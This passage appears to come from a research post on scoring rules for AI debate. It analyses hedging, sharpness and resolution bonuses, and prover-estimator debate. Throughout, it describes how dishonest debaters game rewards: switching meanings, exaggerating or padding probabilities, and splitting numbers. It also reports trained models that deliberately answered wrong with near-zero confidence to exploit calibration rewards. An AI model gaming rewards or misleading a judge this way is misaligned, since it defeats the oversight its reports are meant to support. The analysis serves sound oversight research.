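The iceberg argument shows a more serious weakness. "Its displacement increases" is highly relevant if "its" refers to the ice and air, and true if it refers to the ice alone. A debater that can switch meanings will pass the relevance test with the first meaning and the truth test with the second. The scorer must use the same meaning for both tests, so a relevance test catches empty claims but can't replace cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano made a similar check part of the debate. In each round, a debater can dispute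 whether the answers so far, even if all correct, favour the opponent's conclusion.

### Reading vagueness as bad news

A judge could also discourage vague subclaims by assuming the worst about whatever they leave unclear. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product or describe them vaguely, but can't misstate them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume any missing information is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

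*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) uses a version with whole numbers from 0 to 5. A sender learns the number and wants a receiver to guess as high as possible. The sender may state any range that contains the number, and a sceptical receiver always guesses the bottom of the range. A sender with a 3 therefore gets a guess of 3 by saying "3" or "3 to 5", and a lower guess by stating a range that starts below 3. Because the sender does best by starting the range at the true number, the receiver always learns it.

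A sceptical debate judge would interpret each step in the way that most hurts the debater who made it. The judge would take "its displacement increases" to refer to the ice and air, and the step about spilling to refer to the ice alone, which makes both steps false. The debater would then do better by saying which it meant, and the opponent would know which step to attack.

Opposed debaters should make the judge's work easier. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that a sophisticated decision maker who understands the subject and the parties' interests may not need competition between them. Competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker, but it can reduce the need for knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. These results concern information that the decision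 maker can verify, whereas debaters can also lie. A score or an opponent therefore has to deter lying before scepticism about vagueness can help the judge.

#### Are judges sceptical enough?

Deversi and colleagues had 158 people play their game for 15 rounds in Munich. Senders usually stated a range from their number up to 5, as the theory predicts for senders who hope to fool somebody. The researchers classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated, while the rest tended to guess the middle of the range. When a message was vague or missing, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range on average, although the true number was only about an eighth of the way up.

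Other senders could only state the exact number or stay silent. They stayed silent more often, disclosing something 51.5% of the time, compared with 75% when ranges were allowed. Banning vague statements reduced the mistakes of naive receivers, who most needed help, but the improvement across all receivers was statistically clear only in rounds where senders had followed their best strategy. Receivers became more sceptical with feedback, which suggests that training a judge on debates with known answers could help.

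Truthful detail can mislead too. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complex to make their reports. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and most of this complexity benefited the senders because receivers made systematic mistakes. A judge who demanded precision from debaters might get long definitions that are exact but hard to follow.

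#### When the speaker may not know

Assuming the worst makes sense only if the judge knows the speaker has the information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) concluded that managers will disclose only part of what they know, because investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) proved that, for a wide range of preferences, full disclosure can't be an equilibrium in this situation.

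Suppose that in the game with numbers from 0 to 5, half of all senders don't know their number and have to stay silent. A receiver who reasons perfectly will guess 2 after silence, because the sender may not know the number or may be hiding a low one. Senders with a 0 or a 1 therefore do better by staying silent. In the same way, a debater that knows which step is false can hide among those that can't find the flaw.

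In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) reached a more hopeful result for a sender who gathers information in secret and can misreport it only to a limited extent. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and still learns everything the sender found out. This wouldn't help with a debater that chooses not to gather information.

Honest debaters also have to use vague language, even when they know the answer, so Barnes and colleagues rejected a rule that would make ambiguous arguments lose. Milgrom's salesman can freely disclose everything, whereas a debater with 250 characters has to leave things out. Some evidence suggests that vague language can even help honest communication. In *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, an experiment published in 2022, senders were more accurate, and receivers trusted them more, when imprecise messages were allowed alongside precise ones.

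A judge can allow for this by directing the scepticism at a debater's answers under cross-examination. An honest debater that writes "displacement" to save space can explain what it meant when asked, without weakening its argument. If a debater knows what it meant and still won't say, the judge has good reason to assume the worst. The difficulty remains when neither debater can define a concept in the 200 characters that Barnes and colleagues allowed for an answer, because an honest debater may then look as evasive as a dishonest one.

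## Do sharpness requirements and resolution bonuses work, and whom do they punish?

Stating a probability ten percentage points away from their actual belief worsens a debater's expected Brier score by only 0.01, so a designer who worries about hedging may want a stronger incentive against it. One option is to ban answers near one half, or to give a bonus for answers far from it. Such rules target sharpness, which depends only on the probabilities a debater states. Another option is to give a bonus for resolution, which also depends on which claims prove true.

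### A standard for choosing forecasters

The case for sharpness usually starts from the principle that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, set out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). The paper adds sharpness as a second criterion because calibration often fails to separate good forecasters from bad ones. In its simulation, four forecasters each made 10,000 predictions of a random number. One knew the distribution behind each number, one knew only the long-run distribution, and the other two distorted what they knew. All four looked calibrated on the usual test, but their forecasts differed in width. An interval meant to contain the number 90% of the time was 3.29 units wide for the best-informed forecaster and 4.65 for the one who knew only the long-run distribution.

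For true-or-false claims, the principle agrees exactly with the Brier score. When a calibrated debater gives a claim probability q, its average penalty is q(1 − q), which equals 0.25 − (q − ½)². If sharpness is measured as (q − ½)², the debater's Brier score is 0.25 minus its average sharpness, so the sharpest calibrated debater has the best Brier score.

This works as a way of comparing debaters whose answers are already on record. Gneiting and colleagues took the standpoint of a user choosing between competing forecasters, not of someone deciding how to reward them. A debater rewarded for sharpness can raise its own reward by stating more extreme probabilities, and only the calibration test limits this. That test must tolerate some error. If it allows a gap of five percentage points, a debater can say 94% for claims it believes are 90% likely and still pass over a long record. On a short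 record, honest debaters can fail by chance. With 50 independent claims that are each 90% likely, the share that prove true will be more than five points away from 90% almost a quarter of the time.

A sharpness requirement is even less reliable when the calibration test is weak. Gneiting and colleagues note that a forecaster can match the overall distribution of outcomes and be sharper than one who knows the true probabilities. In a debate where half the subclaims are true, a debater that assigns each one 100% or 0% by coin flip has the right average and perfect sharpness. Gneiting and colleagues recommend ranking forecasters by proper scores, which account for calibration and sharpness together.

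### Banning the middle

A sharpness floor requires every reported probability to be at least a set distance from 50%. If the rules forbid answers between 30% and 70%, a debater whose estimate is 50% must report 30% or 70%. Either answer raises its expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.2² = 0.29. Since the expected penalty is the same for both, the score gives the debater no reason to choose one over the other.

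The floor does penalize evasion more heavily. The debater that can sort subclaims into a 90% pile and a 10% pile gets a Brier score of 0.09 by answering honestly. Without the floor, answering 50% every time gives it 0.25. With the floor, its best constant answers are 30% and 70%, which give it 0.29. Honesty now improves its score by 0.20 instead of 0.16. But if the debater gains more than 0.20 by hiding what it knows, it will say 70% to everything and the judge will learn as little as before.

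The floor also gives debaters more reason to investigate. In the earlier example, where a check moves a belief from 50% to either 30% or 70%, checking lowered the expected penalty by 0.04. With the floor it lowers the penalty by 0.08, because a debater who doesn't check now has an expected penalty of 0.29. This is probably the best argument for a floor, but it applies only where the debater can find something out.

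If it can't, the judge suffers too. A judge who starts at 50% and trusts a 70% whose side was chosen by coin toss does 0.04 worse on the Brier score. A judge who wrongly started at 90% still improves, but by 0.12 instead of the 0.16 an honest 50% would have given.

The rule is especially arbitrary when the flaw is hidden. In the two-step obfuscated argument, where the honest answer is 50% for each step, the floor forces the honest debater to accuse one of the steps, which will be the wrong one half the time. In the 128-step version, where the honest answer is 99.2%, the floor has no effect. The dishonest debater can therefore control how much the rule hurts its opponent by choosing the number of steps.

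### Paying for bold numbers

A designer could leave every answer available and add a bonus for sharpness. Let the reward be

−(q − y)² + λ(q − ½)²,

where q is the debater's answer, y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and λ is now the weight on sharpness. A debater that believes p expects −p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + λ(q − ½)². Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q − p = λ(q − ½), or

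q − ½ = (p − ½)/(1 − λ).

When λ is below 1, the debater's best answer is to multiply its probability's distance from one half by 1/(1 − λ), stopping at 0 or 1.

| Belief | Best answer, λ = 0.25 | Best answer, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 63% | 70% |
| 70% | 77% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

A judge who knows λ can reverse the stretching, but only for answers strictly between 0% and 100%. With λ = 0.5, the debater reports every belief of 75% or more as 100%, so the judge can't tell a fairly likely step from a certain one. A judge who takes the answers at face value does worse. If the judge starts at 50% and the debater correctly believes that a claim is 70% likely, an honest report improves the judge's expected Brier score by 0.04. The exaggerated report of 90% doesn't improve it at all, because 90% is as far from 70% as the judge's original 50%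 was.

At λ = 1 the squares cancel, and the reward becomes ¼ − |q − y|. This is the linear score, which Jolliffe and Stephenson use as their example of an improper score. A debater gets the highest expected score by saying 0% or 100%, unless it believes exactly 50%, in which case every answer does equally well. Above λ = 1, even a debater that believes 50% does best by claiming certainty.

A sharpness bonus can cancel out a known tendency to hedge, but it can also make lying the best strategy. The debater in the earlier example needs a step it knows is only 5% likely. It can say 5%, 50% or 95%, and the judge's chances of being persuaded are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. With the Brier penalty at a weight of 1, its best answer was 50%. A sharpness bonus with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.10 for either extreme answer and nothing for 50%. The honest 5% now earns 0.154, narrowly beating the hedge at 0.150. But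 if the Brier penalty has a weight of 0.75, the same bonus makes 95% the best answer, at 0.26 against 0.21 for the hedge and 0.17 for the honest answer. Because the bonus rewards both extremes equally, the Brier penalty determines whether honesty earns more than lying, and its weight must be above about 0.86 for that to happen.

#### Extra penalties that keep the score proper

Any smooth bonus that depends only on the stated number has this defect because the Brier score barely penalises small shifts in that number. A gain in persuasion has it for the same reason.

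An extra term can avoid the problem if it also depends on the outcome. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) analyses scores that add a fixed penalty whenever the outcome the forecaster rated most likely turns out to be wrong. Suppose the extra penalty is 0.5. A debater that believes 70% has an expected extra penalty of 0.15 for any answer above 50% and 0.35 for any answer below, so 70% is still the best answer. The combined score stays strictly proper because the added term is the zero–one score, which is itself proper. But the zero–one score is the same for 90% and 51%, so the extra penalty does nothing to discourage a debater from lowering its answer from 90% to 51%.

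A designer could instead choose a proper score that is steeper where hedging happens. The usual proper scores for true-or-false claims each have a weight function w(t) over probabilities from 0 to 1. The expected penalty for reporting q while believing p is the integral of |p − t| w(t) between q and p. The Brier score weights all probabilities equally. Concentrating the weight around 50% increases the penalty for retreating to 50% relative to the penalties for other errors.

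In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tried such a score, Beta(8,8), alongside four other strictly proper ones. They trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news forecasting questions and tested it on 965 more.

| Score used in training | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
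| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The score concentrated near one half gave the worst results of the five, though still better than no training. Its weight function may explain why. Under Beta(8,8), the expected penalty for reporting 80% when believing 95% is only about a three-hundredth of the penalty for reporting 50% when believing 90%. Under the Brier score, it is about a seventh. Beta(8,8) puts so much weight on the middle that it does little to teach a model to distinguish likely claims from nearly certain ones, or unlikely claims from nearly impossible ones. Fewer than three in ten of the test questions resolved "yes", so many of the good forecasts were low.

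The comparison is limited because Turtel and colleagues ran the main experiment only once per score, and because the model trained on Beta(8,8) wrote about six times as much text per answer as the one trained on the log score. Still, although all five scores reward honesty in theory, a designer who chose Beta(8,8) to punish hedging would have got a less calibrated forecaster.

### Paying for resolution

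A resolution bonus looks more promising because a debater can't earn it by choosing bold numbers alone. Using Murphy's terms, let the score be

−reliability + w × resolution.

With w = 0, this is a pure calibration score. With w = 1, it is the negative Brier score without the uncertainty term, which the debater can't change on a fixed set of claims. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* shows that every strictly proper score already rewards resolution, so a bonus only changes the size of that reward.

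If the claims are fixed, the debater knows their true probabilities and there is unlimited data, honesty is optimal for any w above 0. An honest debater has a calibration error of zero, the lowest possible, and the highest available resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution equals the variance of the forecaster's answers after each is corrected to the observed frequency. If a debater gives the same number to claims with different probabilities, the correction replaces those probabilities with their average, which reduces the variance. An honest debater gives those claims different numbers, so it loses no variance. A debater that gave each probability its own number, but a false one, would match the honest debater's resolution but have a worse calibration error.

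For the debater with the 90% and 10% piles, w = 2 gives the following scores:

- Honest answers earn 2 × 0.16 = 0.32.
- Answers of 60% and 40% earn 0.32 − 0.09 = 0.23.
- A constant 50% earns 0.

The bonus doubles the penalty for a complete hedge, from 0.16 to 0.32, without penalizing honest reporting. The penalty for the partial hedge stays at 0.09, because distorting the probabilities doesn't change resolution as long as the piles remain separate. These results are what a designer would want, but they assume unlimited data and claims chosen by someone other than the debater.

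#### Slightly different numbers

When there are only a few claims, a debater can earn the full bonus without knowing anything. Suppose half of 100 subclaims are true and the debater assigns them probabilities of 50.01%, 50.02%, 50.03% and so on. Each probability is used for only one claim, so the observed frequency for each is 0 or 1, and measured resolution reaches its maximum of 0.25. The calibration error also rises to about 0.25, but with w = 2 the total is −0.25 + 0.50 = +0.25, compared with 0 for a constant 50%.

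If a debater splits a group of claims that shared one probability, and gives the new groups probabilities almost the same as the old one, reliability and resolution both rise by the same amount, v. The score weights resolution by w, so it changes by (w − 1)v. Debaters therefore gain by splitting groups if w is above 1 and by merging them if w is below 1. Grouping makes no difference only at w = 1, where the bonus disappears.

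Informed debaters can use the trick too. The one with two piles could answer 90.01%, 90.02% and so on, and raise its score from 0.32 to about 0.41. Once every debater splits its answers this way, they all get the same bonus of 0.50, and their scores differ only by the ordinary Brier penalty. The informed debater's lead over the ignorant one is then back to 0.16, instead of the 0.32 the designer intended.

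*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "hedging". In the first, a forecaster changes a forecast beforehand to improve its expected score. In the second, somebody could improve the average score afterwards by relabelling the forecasts. Relabelling can't improve resolution as long as the groups stay the same, so a resolution bonus resists the second kind of hedging but not the first, which is the kind that matters for a debater.

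Even without gaming, small samples distort the measurements. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the standard decomposition overestimates reliability (calibration error) and may overestimate or underestimate resolution. They proposed a better estimate but proved that no unbiased one exists. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the usual method overestimates how well a forecaster would do after recalibration, and that judging forecasters by these two terms alone is misleading.

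Sorting answers into wide bins removes most of the incentive to split. If answers from 40% to 50% form one bin and answers from 50% to 60% form another, an ignorant debater can still divide its answers between the two. With 100 claims and w = 2, that earns it about 0.0025 on average instead of 0.25. To use more bins, it would have to give numbers well away from what it believes, which the calibration term would penalise.

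#### Rewards for variety

Language models tend to give round figures such as 80% or 90%, which hides distinctions they may be able to make, so more varied numbers can be informative. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) rewarded models for using a wider range. One reward was higher for an answer when fewer other answers in the batch had a confidence within one percentage point of its own. Another favoured parts of the scale that the model rarely used. Neither reward depended on whether the answer was right, so a model could have earned both by giving random numbers.

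They also added a reward that did depend on the outcome. It ranks the answers in a batch by confidence and finds how far down the ranking a user could go while keeping the share of wrong answers within a limit, such as 5%. A correct answer is rewarded if it is above that cut-off and penalized if it is below, and a wrong answer gets the reverse.

The main measure was coverage, the share of questions the model could answer while keeping errors among those answers to 5%. On mathematics questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the Brier score and a reward for correct answers had coverage of 0.8%. Adding the two rewards for variety raised this to 16.3%, and adding the outcome-based reward raised it to 42.4%. A broader measure, which averages the error rate over all possible cut-offs, didn't improve with variety alone. On questions outside mathematics, variety alone left coverage almost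 unchanged, at 4.6% compared with 4.9%. Finer-grained confidence scores seem to help mainly when something else teaches the model what the differences between them should mean.

The outcome-based reward isn't proper, however. If the cut-off is fixed, a model that believes its answer is 70% likely to be right does best by saying 100%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach say that the resulting confidence scale need not match probabilities, and they recalibrate it afterwards using questions with known answers. That is fine for deciding which answers to accept, but a debate judge who combines the probabilities of several steps needs actual probabilities. An honest debater that believes ten steps are each 90% likely to be right also shouldn't have to invent differences between them.

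### Debaters that choose their own claims

A debater that writes its own subclaims can approach the maximum resolution of 0.25 without manipulating its probabilities. It adds obvious truths rated 100% and an equal number of obvious falsehoods rated 0%. Its calibration error is zero, and its resolution rises as it adds more padding. With ten serious claims at 50% and 90 obvious ones, its resolution is 0.225. The plain Brier score is vulnerable too, since the same padding cuts the average penalty from 0.25 to 0.025, and adding a resolution bonus increases the reward for padding.

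Language models have learned to produce obvious falsehoods when rewarded only for calibration scores. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained models to answer questions and state their confidence. When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, a 3-billion-parameter model got fewer than one question in a thousand right on every dataset. The same model got 95% of the easy questions in one mathematics set right when they rewarded only correct answers. A wrong answer with a confidence near zero gets an almost perfect score, and a model can always produce a wrong answer. In some runs, the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

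Rewarding correctness fixes this if the reward is large enough. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and the model loses k times its Brier penalty. If the model gives its best answer and honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1 this is p², which rises with p and is never worse than the zero it would get for a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already proved that combining a correctness reward with the Brier score in this way leads to accurate and calibrated answers. With k = 2 the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better on hard questions by deliberately answering wrong.

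Tan and colleagues saw this happen. On a set of questions with some of the source material removed, a model trained with k = 2 got 9.6% of the hardest questions right, compared with 21.0% for one rewarded only for correctness. On the easiest questions the drop was smaller, from 62.7% to 53.0%. On one set of mathematics problems accuracy fell almost to zero, while on another it hardly changed.

A bonus for true subclaims would stop a debater from padding with falsehoods, but it would still reward obvious truths. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in measures of factual precision, which split a text into subclaims and report the share that a source supports. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times can earn a perfect score. Models they trained to make obvious or repetitive claims scored over 80% while giving no substantial information.

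Their repair drops any subclaim that follows from another and weights the rest by how surprising they would be to somebody who knew only what is true of nearly everything in that domain, such as that the subject of a biography is a person. A text that claims a coin landed heads, landed tails, and landed both ways also no longer gets credit for the one that happens to be right. Debaters could use a similar trick. Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so answering 50% to both is perfectly calibrated on any subject.

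In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding a model only for factual precision raised its precision by 24.7 percentage points, but its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because it had added facts that were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision still up 23.1 points. When the researchers also gave the amount of detail a high weight, the model made 88% more factual claims, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. Rewarding debaters for the number of subclaims that hold up would probably have a similar effect.

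### Hard questions

A resolution bonus gives nothing to a debater that honestly can't separate true claims from false ones. If ten steps contain one hidden flaw and the debater gives each a 90% chance of being correct, its resolution is zero. A debater that faces only such arguments gets no bonus, while an equally honest debater that puts the same effort into easy arguments does.

Whether this matters depends on which scores the designer compares. Turtel and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and rewarded each answer by how far its score was above or below the average for that question. A hard question lowers all eight scores, so the model isn't penalised for being asked it. Unlike some training methods, theirs doesn't divide this difference by the spread of the scores, because that would make the strength of the incentive depend on which answers happened to be sampled.

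But this protection disappears when debaters can choose their topics, or when a designer picks the best debater by comparing total scores from different debates. Both would favour debaters that avoid difficult subjects, where a judge most needs their help.

### Comparison with a reference forecaster

Padding and hard questions both distort a score because it isn't adjusted for the difficulty of the claims. The earlier reward for improving on the judge's prior corrects for this by comparing two Brier penalties on the same claims. A weaker model or an untrained copy of the debater could also replace the judge as the reference forecaster.

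The reference forecast has to be based on the content of each claim. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest demanding that a forecaster beat the best unskilled forecast, which for the Brier score is a constant. In debates, a natural choice would be the share of subclaims that proved true in the past, say 80%. That stops a debater from gaining by giving a constant answer, but not by padding. Rating an obvious truth at 100% would still beat the reference's Brier score by 0.04, and rating an obvious falsehood at 0% would beat it by 0.64. A reference based on each claim's content would give the truth 99% and the falsehood 1%, leaving only 0.0001 to gain from either.

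On hard questions, such a reference will usually also be near 50%, so an honest 50% earns about zero. If the reference was overconfident, the honest answer earns a positive reward. But as with the judge's prior, the comparison doesn't increase the penalty for hedging.

Tests of AI forecasters already use comparisons of this kind. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores agents by their edge over the market consensus, a measure that an accompanying paper proved strictly proper. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to AI agents, includes a proof that its Brier skill score is strictly proper, even when an agent assigns probabilities to only some outcomes.

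#### Dividing by the reference's score

Dividing by the reference's score, as weather forecasters' skill scores do, can make the comparison improper. In another paper from 1973, *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*, Murphy examined two versions of this score and found both improper. Standardising each forecast separately can encourage considerable hedging, while standardising a whole collection encourages only a little, and less as the collection grows. With 100 or more forecasts, the collection version is approximately strictly proper.

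A worked example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the reference says r, the debater believes p and says q, and the score divides the debater's penalty by the reference's penalty on the same claim. The expected ratio is

p(1 − q)²/(1 − r)² + (1 − p)q²/r².

It is smallest when the odds q/(1 − q) equal p/(1 − p) × (r/(1 − r))². If the judge's prior of 90% is the reference and the debater knows the step is only 50% likely, these odds are 81 to 1 and the debater's best answer is 98.8%. The judge has put too much trust in a shaky step, and the score rewards the debater for encouraging that trust. This happens because the reference's penalty is tiny when the step proves true, so the penalty for any doubt the debater expressed would be large by comparison.

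Dividing total penalties instead of separate ones weakens the distortion. If the debater believes 50% about each of ten independent steps and the reference says 90% for all of them, the debater's best-scoring answer is about 58%. With 100 steps it is about 50.5%, which fits Murphy's finding. The distortion still matters in a debate that scores only a handful of subclaims.

*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes a fix that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994, in which the divisor depends on the forecast and the reference but not on the outcome. For the Brier score, the designer divides the difference between the two penalties by (1 − r)² if the debater's answer is above the reference r, and by r² if it is below. The resulting score is proper because the debater faces an ordinary Brier score on each side of the reference, though on a different scale, and an answer on the wrong side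 has a negative expected reward.

In debates, however, this repair would bring padding back. If the reference gives an obvious truth 99% and the debater says 100%, the difference of 0.0001 is divided by 0.01², or 0.0001, so the debater earns the maximum reward of 1 for saying something everybody knew. The plain difference is therefore better when debaters write their own claims.

The table compares the rules, with the last column showing how each treats a debater that honestly believes 50%.

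| Rule | What it stops | What it invites | Effect on an honest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers between 30% and 70% | Answers near one half | Coin tosses, or a constant 70% | Penalty rises by 0.04 |
| Sharpness bonus, λ = 0.5 | Some retreats to the middle | Exaggeration; beliefs of 75% or more become 100% | No direct cost, but a belief of 60% becomes 70% |
| Resolution bonus, w = 2 | One constant answer to everything | Slightly different numbers and padding | Earns no bonus |
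| Reward for varied numbers | Rounding | Invented differences | Must vary answers it believes are equal |
| Ratio to the reference, claim by claim | Little | Agreeing with the reference too strongly | With a reference of 90%, best answer becomes 98.8% |
| Difference from a reference that reads the claims | Padding | Attempts to influence the reference | No cost; a gain if the reference was overconfident |

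## Can an opponent who hunts for errors force useful probabilities?

A designer can reward an opponent for exploiting any probability that is too high or too low, instead of adjusting the score. Prover-estimator debate works this way. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, the estimator assigns each one a probability, and the prover then looks for a probability to attack. The estimator doesn't defend a case of its own, so it has no reason to distort its probabilities to impress a judge. It could still assign 50% to every subclaim, so the rules have to penalize that.

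### How the debate runs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. In the corrected version, a debate goes through these steps:

1. The prover says whether the original claim is true or false, and the estimator gives its probability that the claim is true. A computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and the prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
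2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false.
4. The computer draws one combination and works out whether the current claim would be true if those answers were right. It compares this result with the estimator's earlier probability for the claim.
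5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of splits, the prover makes a last call of "too high" or "too low", and the judge rules on whether the final claim is true.

Steps 4 and 6 use the same scoring rule, in which the result counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A prover that said "too low" scores the result minus the estimator's probability, and a prover that said "too high" scores the estimator's probability minus the result. A prover that said "about right" scores 0. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

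Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 30%, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 60% for the claim. Before any weighting, a prover that said "too low" gains 0.3 on average, and one that said "too high" loses 0.3. The prover must answer before it sees the new probabilities, so it earns this reward only by predicting which way the estimator will contradict itself.

The stakes grow by the same factor each round. With a factor of 4 and two splits, the reward in step 1 is worth up to 1/64, the two consistency checks have weights of 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's ruling has a weight of 1. Without this growth, an estimator could gain by lying in the early rounds and switching to the truth before the judge got involved. Because the stakes grow, the estimator loses more by switching than it could have gained by lying.

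### Ten subclaims and one flaw

Suppose that in the last round of a debate, the prover has produced ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. The prover will pick one of the ten for the judge to rule on.

Whichever subclaim the prover picks is true nine times in ten. If the estimator gives each subclaim 90%, saying "too low" gains 0.1 nine times and loses 0.9 once, and saying "too high" does the reverse, so neither challenge gains anything on average. If the estimator gives each subclaim 50%, saying "too low" gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average.

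The prover may know more than this. The table shows its best average gain in three cases.

| Estimator's answers | Prover can't find the flaw | Prover has narrowed it to two subclaims | Prover knows the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% for all ten | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% for the two suspects, 100% for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0% for the false one, 100% for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

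So the estimator's probabilities only have to be as informative as the prover could have made them. If the estimator alone knows which subclaim is false, it can answer 90% for every subclaim and lose nothing.

Small hedges bring a larger penalty here than under the Brier score. An estimator that reports 80% when its own estimate is 90% adds 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty, but it loses 0.1 to a prover that answers "too low". The loss is the gap between the reported probability and the correct one, while the added Brier penalty is the square of that gap, which is much smaller when the gap is small.

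A score based on plain distance normally pushes forecasters to 0% or 100%, but it doesn't here because the prover chooses the direction. The estimator is like a bookmaker who must let customers bet either way at the posted odds. If the estimator raised a 90% answer to 100%, the prover could say "too high" and the estimator would lose 0.1. This works only if the prover responds to the estimator's numbers. If the prover always said "too low", the estimator would do best to always answer 100%.

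### Finding numbers that the prover can't beat

An honest estimator needs to arrive at the right level of doubt even when it can't locate a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover strategy, some estimator strategy of limited size leaves the prover almost nothing to exploit. This is the main step in proving the protocol sound, meaning that a dishonest prover can't expect to do well.

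The proof builds the estimator's strategy by repeated correction. The procedure starts with a uniform distribution, in which every combination of answers is equally likely, so every subclaim gets 50%. It then searches for a test, based on the prover's strategy, that can distinguish between the correct answers and answers drawn from this distribution. If a test succeeds by more than a small margin, the procedure shifts the probabilities to weaken that test and searches again. It stops when no such test remains, at which point this prover cannot distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth by more than that margin.

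With the ten subclaims, a simple test works at first because "true" is more common among the correct answers than among the draws. The corrections raise the probabilities to close to 90%. If the prover can tell that the seventh subclaim is suspicious, another test now works, and the corrections lower that subclaim's probability and raise the others. Otherwise, the probabilities stay near 90%. The constructed estimator starts fully hedged and becomes more informative only where the prover could have detected the hedging.

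Over a whole debate, this limits the prover's average payoff to roughly the reward in step 1 times the share of questions it answers correctly. With a reward of 1/64, a prover that is right 70% of the time can expect at most about 0.011, while an honest prover with suitable arguments can guarantee the full 0.0156. A designer can therefore tell from the prover's payoff whether training has worked.

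Nobody can run the proof's correction procedure in practice, because each step compares the estimator's numbers with the correct answers. The proof shows only that a good strategy exists, so training has to find one by other means, as Guan and Hou tried to do with language models. The size of the strategy also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because it treats every combination of answers separately. Going from four subclaims to ten multiplies the bound on its size by about 10,000.

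The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the estimator may be badly wrong about a particular one. And it assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium), but in training both would normally change at once.

### Stable and delicate arguments

A judge could achieve soundness alone by rejecting every argument. The protocol must also let an honest prover win, so the prover's argument must still hold despite a little doubt.

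Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with ρ. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is within e of the correct answer, which is 0% or 100%. An argument is ρ-stable if the parent claim's probability must then be within ρ × e of its own correct answer, whatever joint distribution the estimator uses. When ρ is low, small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause only a small error in the parent claim's.

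A majority vote is fairly stable. Suppose a conclusion stands if more than half of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. Overturning it requires 15 of the 60 to fail. If the estimator assigns each of the 60 a 5% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is three. The conclusion is most likely to be overturned if studies fail in groups of exactly 15, which can happen at most 20% of the time (3/15). Five points of doubt about each study can therefore lower the conclusion's probability by at most 20 points, so ρ is 4.

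A chain of ten necessary steps is much more fragile, because one failure breaks it. With five points of doubt about each step, the estimator can assign a 50% probability to exactly one step failing. That lowers the conclusion's probability by 50 points, so ρ is 10.

### What saying 50% costs on a true claim

If a debate about a true claim has two splits, and every split in the argument has a ρ of 4, the rewards grow by the same factor of 4. The prover also has to know the correct answer to each subclaim it uses.

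The estimator's error on the original claim is e₂. After each split, the honest prover picks the subclaim where the estimator's error is largest. That error is e₁ after the first split and e₀ after the second.

In the first consistency check, the estimator's stated probability is off by e₂, and the probability implied by its new answers is off by at most 4e₁. The two must therefore differ by at least e₂ − 4e₁ in the direction the prover called. The same reasoning applies to the second check, and the judge's ruling pays the prover e₀. With the weights included, the prover's expected gain is at least

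(e₂ − 4e₁)/16 + (e₁ − 4e₀)/4 + e₀ = e₂/16.

The terms in the middle cancel. (The published proof uses the same sum, although the printed line has slips in its signs and indices.)

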